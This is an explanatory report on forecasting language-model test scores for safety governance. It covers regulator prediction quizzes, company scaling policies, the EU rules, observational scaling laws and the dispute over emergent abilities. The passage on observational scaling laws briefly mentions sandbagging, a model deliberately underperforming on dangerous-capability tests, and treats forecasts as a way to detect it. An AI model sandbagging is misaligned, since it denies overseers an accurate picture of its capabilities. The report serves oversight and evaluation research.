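Chan imagines a developer that has finished a model and applied to a regulator for permission to release it. The regulator looks at the tests the developer has run and builds a new set of the same general kind, with more varied inputs. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they cannot run the new tests, and describes the tests to them in detail. The staff predict whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does.

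If the staff did little better than chance, they would probably also be poor at predicting how the model would behave with the public. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block release or further training until the developer's forecasts improved.

A developer can beat chance without understanding its model. If the model fails nine tasks in ten, a developer that predicts failure every time will be right 90 percent of the time. Chan suggests the better standard of comparing the developer's forecasts with those of a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. A developer that cannot beat the control group has learned little from its own tests.

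Chan has doubts about the whole idea. A developer unsure how its model will behave could simply run more tests without predicting the results. If these also suggested that the model was safe, releasing it might be justified even if some results had been surprising. It may also turn out that nobody predicts such results well. That would be worth knowing, but repeating the quiz for every model would have little point. Nobody knows how much information the staff should get, either. With too little, even experts on a well-understood model would fail.

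There is some evidence that people can predict results beyond the tests they have run. Researchers at Anthropic found that the risk from the worst queries to a model follows a power law as the number of queries grows. They used this to forecast rare behavior from samples orders of magnitude smaller, and checked the forecasts against measurements. But these forecasts concern one model under heavier use. Chan's quiz also tests an existing model, and provides little evidence about whether the developer could have predicted its abilities before training. A forum proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, is closer to *Certified Safe* because it suggests that developers might have to pass a prediction test at regular checkpoints before continuing to train.

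Chan also argues that underestimating a model's capabilities is usually worse than overestimating them, because a developer may then release something harmful. But if the regulator penalizes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the prediction, or penalizing developers who repeatedly overestimate.

For numerical scores, the regulator can calculate how much exaggeration to expect. Suppose it imposes four penalty points for each point a forecast is too low and one for each point it is too high. The developer then minimizes its expected penalty by forecasting the score that it thinks the model has an 80 percent chance of staying below, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Over many tests, about one result in five should exceed the forecast. If only one in fifty does, the developer is deliberately forecasting too high or is badly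 calibrated. Results from a single model tend to be correlated, so the regulator would need results from several models to be confident.

### Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. In *Published company policies*, METR presents it as an illustration, not a recommendation. It calls for a forecast of how much compute a model would need to reach a given score, whereas the other proposals call for predicting a given model's score or behavior.

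The developer sets ceilings on ordinary benchmarks, somewhat below the best scores of early 2024, and fits scaling laws to estimate how much compute its models would need to exceed them. Every three to six months it shares its scores and estimates with an outside auditor, and it gives its chief executive periodic forecasts of when a ceiling will be reached. Once a model reaches a ceiling, the developer must write a safety case before each larger run, arguing, partly from scaling laws, that the run will not cross a danger threshold without the necessary protections. An outside organization must approve the safety case.

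Such forecasts can be sensitive to small errors. Take the power law given earlier, with b = 0.15 and a model that gets 60 percent of a test wrong after 10^25 operations. The formula predicts that error will fall to 50 percent at about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. If real models' error rates are 3 points lower than the curve predicts, they will reach 50 percent at about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, with a third less compute. A developer that planned its next run for 3 × 10^25 operations would expect to stay under the ceiling but would exceed it.

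Under the template, the trigger is crossing a ceiling, so a wrong forecast has no consequences of its own. But the regular meetings with an auditor would produce a dated series of forecasts, which is more than most developers have published.

### What a review could consist of

Once a developer has ruled out the ordinary explanations, it has to find out why the forecast was wrong. Shevlane and colleagues list three responses to worrying test results that would also suit surprising ones. The developer can study how the capability arose. It can change the architecture, data or training tasks, as long as the change fixes the underlying problem rather than just lowering the test score. Or it can train a smaller model than it had planned.

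A developer can test an explanation by making another forecast. If it suspects that new programming data caused the jump, it can train two small models, one with the data and one without, and predict the difference in their scores before testing them. A correct prediction would be much better evidence of understanding than the revised forecasts in *Certified Safe*, because the developer would be predicting the effect of a cause and not just extending a curve. This test would not work for abilities that appear only in large models.

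In the meantime, the developer should protect the model according to the new score rather than the old forecast, and widen its tests for dangerous abilities. A company can also make a pause less disruptive by preparing for it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend having other useful projects ready to run on the idle chips, and avoiding firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

### What current rules require

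Neither the main company policies nor the EU's rules appear to require developers to forecast a planned model's test scores, or to hold a review when a forecast fails. METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies, and it lists capability thresholds among the policies' common elements.

Anthropic's policy once came closer to requiring forecasts. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold buffer for further scaling, which only makes sense if the company can predict the effects of scaling. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions,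 and it relied on rough ones instead. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results on the same tasks. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, does not require a forecast of a planned model's scores, though it includes a test for whether the overall pace of progress has doubled relative to an expected rate. Anthropic also publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, whether or not it expected the improvement.

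Anthropic has since shown that a company can pause without a missed forecast. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

Google's framework compares a new version with the last one it fully assessed. OpenAI's 2023 plan to register predictions did not become a requirement in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that policy covers minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but without a written forecast to measure those gains against.

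Industry guidance uses expected growth mainly to decide when to test. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, lists planned increases in model size and early signs of new capabilities among the things to consider.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to forecast compute. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter also forecast capabilities. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so a company could write "between 2027 and 2029" without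 predicting any test scores.

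## Observational scaling laws: forecasting from models already published

OpenAI could forecast some of GPT-4's scores because it had trained a series of small models in the same way. Few outsiders can afford that, and companies often keep the compute of their best models secret. But anyone can look up the benchmark scores of hundreds of models that other people have trained. An observational scaling law is fitted to these published models instead of to models trained for the purpose. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed the approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and tested it on about 100 models.

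Published models are hard to fit with one curve because developers get very different results from the same compute. BLOOM, a model from an international research collaboration, took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations to train and scored 31 percent on the MMLU exam. Meta's Llama-2-7B took less than a quarter of that compute and scored 44 percent. Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

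### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues used 77 pretrained models from 21 families for their main analysis. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with much the same recipe. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school mathematics and Python programming.

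Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so much of the information in the eight columns is redundant. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the columns that preserve the most variation between models. The top component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the top three together for about 97 percent. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming. A model's values on these components are its capability measures, S.

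Within a family, each capability measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ_f × log10(C) + ν_f,

where f stands for the family. The slope θ_f is the capability that the family gains from each tenfold increase in compute, and ν_f sets its starting level. For the top component, this line explained more than 90 percent of the variation within each family. But the slopes differed a lot. A tenfold increase in compute raised the top component by 0.52 for Llama-2 and by only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family. If OPT's line continued that far, an OPT model would need something like 70 times as much compute as Llama-2-7B to match it.

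The last step connects the capability measures to the score the forecaster cares about:

score = σ(β·S + α), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero for weak models and flattens out near 100 percent. The forecaster fits β and α to all the models at once, across model families.

This example shows the whole calculation with invented numbers, two benchmarks and one capability measure, S. Suppose the average model scores 50 percent on one benchmark and 40 percent on the other, and the analysis gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A model that scores 60 and 70 percent is 0.10 and 0.30 above average, so S = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.30. If the fitted curve for a test of long computer tasks is σ(8S − 3), the model's predicted score is σ(−0.6), or about 35 percent.

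Suppose this model belongs to family A and used 10^24 operations, and that smaller models in the family had values of −0.30 at 10^22 and 0 at 10^23. The slope is 0.30 per tenfold increase in operations, so a family A model with 10^25 operations should reach 0.60 and score 86 percent. Family B has a slope of 0.20 and a value of 0.10 at 10^23, so its model with 10^25 operations should reach 0.50 and score 73 percent.

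Capability measures built this way have a ceiling. In the example, a perfect score on both benchmarks gives S = 0.78, so family A's line can't continue to 0.90 at 10^26 operations. GPT-4 already scored about 95 percent on two of the 2024 benchmarks and between 86 and 90 percent on three others, so a forecaster would need a harder set to separate today's leading models.

### How the method did on held-out models

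To simulate a forecast, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, none with more compute than Llama-2-7B, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent because models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the forecast harder by removing the school mathematics benchmark from the table and lowering the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value. With the usual cutoff, many of the models used for fitting would already have been close to perfect.

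The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they reported, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Forecast from capability measures | Forecast from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 points | 11 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 points | 14 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 points | 25 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 points | 35 points |

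Capability measures clearly forecast better than compute when the models come from many families. The forecasts are good enough to show that these skills don't appear without warning, though with an error of 10 points, a fairly large surprise could still go unnoticed. Ruan and colleagues drew 95 percent confidence intervals around some of the curves, and the observed scores fell inside them. The intervals can be wide when few of the weaker models do better than guessing, as with the Persian questions.

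The team also registered its fitted formulas in the paper's first version, in May 2024, and promised to check them after four months. By September it had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model at the time. The formulas for the four tasks held up well. One for school mathematics problems was somewhat off but followed the general trend.

Ruan and colleagues also tested agents, models that take many actions in a row to complete a task. On two collections of agent tasks, they held out the best 10 percent of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and predicted their scores using only weaker models. The errors were about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. The programming benchmark had the largest weight in both prediction formulas. The result is impressive, but it rests on three scores. When the team held out a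 fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger ones, which is the worse direction of error for safety.

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, depends on the model. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to school mathematics scores without the technique and another to scores with it. The curves give 6.5 percent without it and 16.7 percent with it at the level of Llama-2-7B, and 17 and 61 percent at the level of Llama-2-70B, which used ten times the compute. A forecaster who measured a gain of 10 points on the small model and added 10 points to the forecast for the large one would have been 34 points too low. On the held-out models, the curves' typical error was about 3 points without the technique and 7 with it, compared with 6 and 19 for forecasts from compute.

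This kind of analysis takes little compute because it requires no model training. A forecaster also doesn't need to test every public model. Ruan and colleagues predicted the mathematics curves nearly as accurately with a varied set of 12 of the 47 weaker models as with all 47. Random subsets gave much less accurate predictions.

### The catch for a model that does not exist yet

In all of these tests, the forecaster already had the stronger model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. The forecast of GPT-4's agent score, for example, used GPT-4's own results on MMLU and on programming problems. A developer about to start training has no such scores, so it has to estimate the capability measures from compute, which requires the slope and level of the model family's line.

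A new recipe makes a new family, and nobody knows its efficiency until some of its models exist. Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained one small model of a new family C, using 10^23 operations, and measured S at 0.05. A family C model trained with 10^25 operations will score 65 percent on the computer tasks if C has the same slope as B, and 90 percent if C has the same slope as A. Without any small models, the developer can only guess which existing family the new one will resemble.

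Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply directly to decisions made before pretraining. When they forecast from compute within a single family, they typically needed at least five models, and even then the forecast could be poor. The Qwen1.5 and OPT families each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, are more hopeful. They collected results for 485 published models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. Families were often similar enough that a forecaster could train a single model from a new family and take the other parameters from an existing family. But those laws predict loss, and for benchmark scores the choice of existing family could easily change the forecast substantially, since the capability slopes in Ruan and colleagues' data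 range from 0.13 to 0.58.

The method is better suited to the period after training and before the expensive tests. A developer can run cheap benchmarks on the finished model, use them to predict its score on an expensive test of hacking or autonomous work, and then run that test. A score far below the forecast would again suggest poor elicitation or sandbagging, while one far above it might mean that part of the training taught that skill specifically. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, has used the same approach to forecast scores on agent benchmarks. Leaked benchmark questions, which Ruan and colleagues did not account for, would inflate the capability measures and make a genuine result on the expensive test look like sandbagging.

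### Typical errors of other methods

A developer can avoid the problem of unknown efficiency by first training its own small models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) call such a set a model ladder in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. It used the same architecture and data mixture as the two models they wanted to predict, which had about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1 percent of the compute used for those two models.

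Their forecast has two steps. In place of the overall loss, they use the loss on the correct answers to one benchmark, which they fit to the model's size N and its number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

A sigmoid then converts this loss to accuracy. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 3.8 points on average for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger, and by less than 2 points on four of the benchmarks. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D gave an average error of over 30 points.

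An error of 4 points is very good for such a long extrapolation. By the usual estimate, the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder. But the team made several choices that helped. It left out two benchmarks whose results were too noisy. It scored the models by which answer they assigned the highest probability instead of asking them to pick a letter, because models can't pick letters until they have several billion parameters. It also predicted the models' performance during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

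The best formula also varied by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard method missed the smaller target's score by 16.9 percent of its value, while a version based on ordinary language-modeling loss missed by only 1.4 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the standard method was better, with an error of 1.4 percent against 4.5 percent for the loss-based version. This is another reason to register the formula along with the expected score. Bhagia and colleagues also found that benchmarks on which a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training tended to have the largest forecast errors, so a developer can tell in advance where it needs a wider interval.

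Even a perfect method would sometimes miss, because training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce slightly different models. Because of this variation, Choshen and colleagues put the best achievable error in predicting loss at about 4 percent. An error that size is large in terms of exam scores, since in McAleese's fit for GPT-4, a difference of about 1 percent in loss corresponded to 7 points on MMLU.

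In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023), David Owen tested forecasts on public models from 11 architectures at 36 sizes. He estimated each model's loss from its size and data, fitted a curve from loss to benchmark score with the strongest models held out, and used the curve to predict their scores. On benchmarks that average over many tasks, forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute missed by 6 points on average, and forecasts across larger increases missed by more. The method needed models that had already made some progress on a benchmark, because a steep rise was hard to predict from models that all scored badly.

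Performance on single tasks was harder to predict. The error was under 10 percent for more than half of the tasks, but much larger for a minority, especially multiple-choice ones. A developer that bases its prediction interval on the typical error will therefore see more surprises than it planned for, and most will come from quirks of particular tests.

A forecaster can also make predictions without small models. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 written descriptions of tests and asked it to predict the scores that research papers had reported. The descriptions covered the task, data, prompts and scoring, but not the benchmark's name. On papers from 2025, published after GPT-5's training data ended, its predictions missed by 14.6 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. Its most confident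 predictions missed by 9.9 points. On a smaller sample, human experts missed by 19.6 points and GPT-5 by 13.6.

These predictions estimate how existing models will do on new tests, but a developer planning a training run wants to know how a model it hasn't trained yet will do on existing tests. They would be most useful for a test of dangerous capabilities that nobody has run a model on yet.

The table converts each method's error into a rough 90 percent prediction interval, assuming the errors are normally distributed. Owen's results suggest that real errors have fatter tails, so the true intervals are probably wider.

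| Method | What the forecaster needs | Typical error | Rough 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ladder | 16 small models with the same recipe | 4 points | ±8 |
| Curve through public models, broad benchmarks | Size and data of the planned model | 6 points | ±12 |
| Capability measures, four "emergent" tasks | The new model's ordinary benchmark scores | 6 to 11 points | ±9 to ±19 |
| GPT-5 reading a description | A written account of the test | 14.6 points | ±30 |

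The tests differ in difficulty, so the ranking is approximate. Still, only a developer can use the most accurate method before training.

### Does compute still predict capability?

Most of these methods start from pretraining compute or the loss it produces. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that neither reliably predicts a particular model's scores.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts of average performance. Scores on only 18 tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one body of web text looked better or worse than models trained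 on another, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code.

A trend in one study also did not always appear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found clear differences on three. On a test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one study but changed direction in the other, which had used fewer answer choices. They studied fairly small models without later training, and they say better techniques might make forecasts more reliable. Even so, a developer can't assume that a formula will work for a task because it worked for a similar one.

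Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found more regularity by estimating the score that the best 2 percent of finished models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the score of a typical model. Their data covered about 7,000 versions of open models on six benchmarks. They fitted a sigmoid to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

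There are reasons for caution about this result. An error of 2 points means that up to 4 percent of new models beat a curve that only 2 percent should have beaten. A baseline that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid, so compute helped, but not enormously. Zhang and colleagues also checked the curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether the relationship lasts, but not whether it extends to a model larger than any before it.

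Mathematics was the clear exception, as later models kept beating the curve fitted to earlier ones at the same level of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period the data covered. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept their advantage.

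Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models with only pretraining were already close to the best achievable score on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. Reinforcement learning and similar methods can greatly improve reasoning without changing pretraining compute. Dangerous abilities such as hacking seem likely to behave more like mathematics than like factual knowledge. If they do, pretraining compute will be least reliable for forecasting the abilities that matter most.

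Lourie and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because individual models can scatter widely below a fairly stable upper edge. A regulator who wants to know what anyone could build with 10^25 operations can use the edge, but a developer that has promised to forecast its own next model needs to know how far below the edge that model will land.

The effect of reinforcement learning is even clearer in the leading companies' models. Besides GPT-4o and o1, Kaplan points to Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. Epoch AI notes that the faster rise in its index since April 2024 roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models and the companies' greater focus on reinforcement learning.

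Ruan and colleagues' method would suffer less from this than a formula based on compute, because it can estimate a finished model's capabilities from its benchmark scores. But it also assumes that the relationship between ordinary benchmarks and the target test stays the same. If a company trains a model heavily on mathematics problems, the model's mathematics score may rise without a matching gain on agent tasks. The 2024 tests mostly used basic prompting. Some models do a great deal of computing while they answer, and Ruan and colleagues left the study of such models for future work.

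In the same December 4, 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more compute) has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who fit a curve to those estimates will underestimate how much capability Anthropic gets from its compute.

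Old curves also go out of date as methods improve. *Certified Safe* cites a trend in which the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, so after sixteen months a developer needs only a quarter as much. In the invented example, that adds 0.18 to family A's capability measure. A model trained with 10^24 operations would score 70 percent on the computer tasks, while the older curve would still predict 35. A developer can partly correct for this by fitting its forecast to small models that use the new methods, but it still has to estimate how much reinforcement learning will add.

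The amount of compute that goes into a single model has become a poor basis for deciding whether that model needs a forecast. Under the threshold in *Certified Safe*, Anthropic would probably not have had to file forecasts for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because finding better methods takes many experiments.

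## Emergent abilities: when the metric makes the jump

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested their forecasts on four tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, that had been at the center of a dispute since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities are absent in small models and present in large ones, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from small models. If so, a forecast made before training would fail on new abilities. A year later, three Stanford researchers replied that most of these jumps in ability came from how people scored the tests.

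### The 2022 list

Wei and colleagues collected published scores from five families of models and plotted them against training compute. They called an ability emergent if models did no better than guessing up to some scale and then did much better than guessing. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much.

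Another example was a test of word meanings. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM succeeded with about eight times the compute and no major changes of the kind they suggested.

Two of the researchers also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, by hand. They classed 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. No model did better than guessing on another 45, and the other 40 fit none of these groups. The researchers acknowledged that deciding what counted as "near-random" was partly a matter of judgment.

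The study didn't compare the scores with forecasts, so the claim that these abilities were unpredictable was an inference from the shape of the curves. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that it is very hard to say which of a model's abilities are surprising, given the size of the training data. A dated forecast at least records what someone expected the model to do.

Wei and colleagues suspected that the scoring might explain the jumps. On six emergent tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual score. The loss fell even among small models that scored no better than chance, but it did not predict when the score would rise sharply. They also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

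### The 2023 reply

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with scale. Scores appear to jump when the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. Using few test questions makes the jump look sharper, because very low success rates show up as zero.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make a skill seem to appear suddenly. It used four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, the skill seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, the improvement was gradual. With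 more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reexamined BIG-Bench and found that at most 5 of its 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two of them accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities on a hand-made list of emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence by itself, because the same two metrics may also score many tasks that improved smoothly. In a more direct test, the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a two-way question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer. The jumps disappeared.

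The researchers could also create an apparent jump by changing the metric. Image networks got steadily better at recognizing handwritten characters as they grew, but they seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when a set of images counted only if the network got every one right.

Their appendix also weakens the 2022 check that used partial credit. One metric in that check was BLEU, a translation score based on matching strings of up to four words. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no four-word string. A jump in BLEU score is therefore poor evidence of a jump in ability.

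An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggested that the result might end a worry about larger models. The paper itself is more careful, saying that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis and that language models may still have real ones.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^10. The last column of the table shows the score if the forecast of p is wrong by 3 points in either direction.

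| Success on each step | Score on the whole task | Score if p is off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| 80% | 11% | 7% to 16% |
| 90% | 35% | 25% to 48% |
| 95% | 60% | 43% to 82% |

When the per-step success rate p rises from 60 to 80 percent, the score gains about 10 points. Another 15-point rise in p, to 95 percent, adds 49 points to the score. At 50 percent per step, the score is 0.1 percent, and a model would get zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. A researcher who saw only the final scores would report that the ability was missing and then appeared.

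Schaeffer and colleagues write the same argument in terms of loss. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and a task that needs L correct tokens has

score = p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

Taking logarithms gives −log(score) = L(N/c)^α, which is a power law again. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems has the same form, with compute in place of parameters. This may partly explain why the formula worked on problems with all-or-nothing grading.

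### Forecasting the smooth quantity first

A forecaster can therefore fit a curve to p, extend it to the planned model, and calculate the score from the result. The prediction interval has to be converted the same way. A small percentage error in p becomes a percentage error about ten times as large in the score, so a developer that expects p to be 90 percent, give or take 3 points, should register a score of 35 with a range from 25 to 48. That range extends further above 35 than below it, and is about three times as wide as the range for a p of 80 percent with the same 3-point uncertainty.

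A fixed margin on the score would miss some large surprises and flag some ordinary errors. Suppose a developer allows 10 points either way. If it forecasts a p of 60 percent and the model reaches 78, the score is 8 percent instead of the forecast 0.6, so the developer doesn't review the result even though the model beat its step forecast by six times the expected error. If it forecasts 95 percent and the model reaches 93, the score is 48 percent instead of 60, and the developer reviews an ordinary miss.

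The average p isn't enough to calculate the score, because failures tend to cluster. If a model never fails on half the problems and succeeds at 80 percent of the steps on the other half, its average p is 90 percent, but its score is about 55 percent, not the 35 percent calculated from the average. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps aren't really independent. A forecaster has to check how well the formula predicts smaller models' scores from p, and widen the interval if the predictions are poor.

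The tests must also record partial progress. Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on the 13 hacking challenges it never finished. A forecaster can't extrapolate from those zeros, but could use the share of stages completed.

### When the harm is all-or-nothing

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, object that in many policy settings the metric that matters may itself be discontinuous. For example, an intruder may have to get past all ten defenses to steal the data. As p, the chance of getting past each defense, rises from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of theft rises from about one in nine to three in five. The smooth improvement at each step doesn't make the theft less harmful. With p at 80 percent, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts already has a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

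This is a good reason to keep the all-or-nothing score, but not to stop forecasting the smooth one. The developer should register both, because it needs p to anticipate the change and the all-or-nothing score to decide what protection the model requires.

### Jumps that a smooth metric does not remove

The method works only if p itself rises smoothly, which it doesn't on some tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they used a probability-based metric.

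Schaeffer, the first author of the 2023 paper, later found a limit to its advice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual multiple-choice questions through five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90 percent of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the offered answers added up to 1 reduced that share to 40 percent. Using the Brier score did not help, and accuracy tracked compute even less well.

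To forecast whether a model will get a question right, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and a tempting wrong one 0.01, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong.

Random variation between training runs can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models could do it and others couldn't, with a clear gap between the two groups. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could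 easily see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the team measured continuous loss instead of exact answers.

The same split appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters when researchers reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some versions scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned the format, and the others scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

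A single expected score is misleading for such an ability. If a planned model has a 30 percent chance of scoring about 80 and a 70 percent chance of scoring about 5, the average is 27.5, which no run will produce. The developer should register the probability of success and the expected score if the run succeeds. The developer will get only one result, so a score of 80 will not show whether the 30 percent was right.

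In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of emergent abilities. They studied models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size, as the models learned simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next, at a different time in each run. Larger models made this jump earlier and more reliably. The jump coincided with changes in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Copying the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the previous checkpoint reproduced most of the ability.

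In these cases the jump comes from the model rather than the metric. But the largest model had 410 million parameters, the main tests covered single tokens, and developers don't train a leading commercial model ten times to measure how much the results vary.

### Reversals and new recipes

Smooth metrics also can't help when a trend reverses, as it did for GPT-4 on the betting task Hindsight Neglect and on some of the 46 tasks Lourie and colleagues re-examined. Zhao and colleagues can explain some of the reversals. On a counting task, they found that average accuracy fell over certain ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

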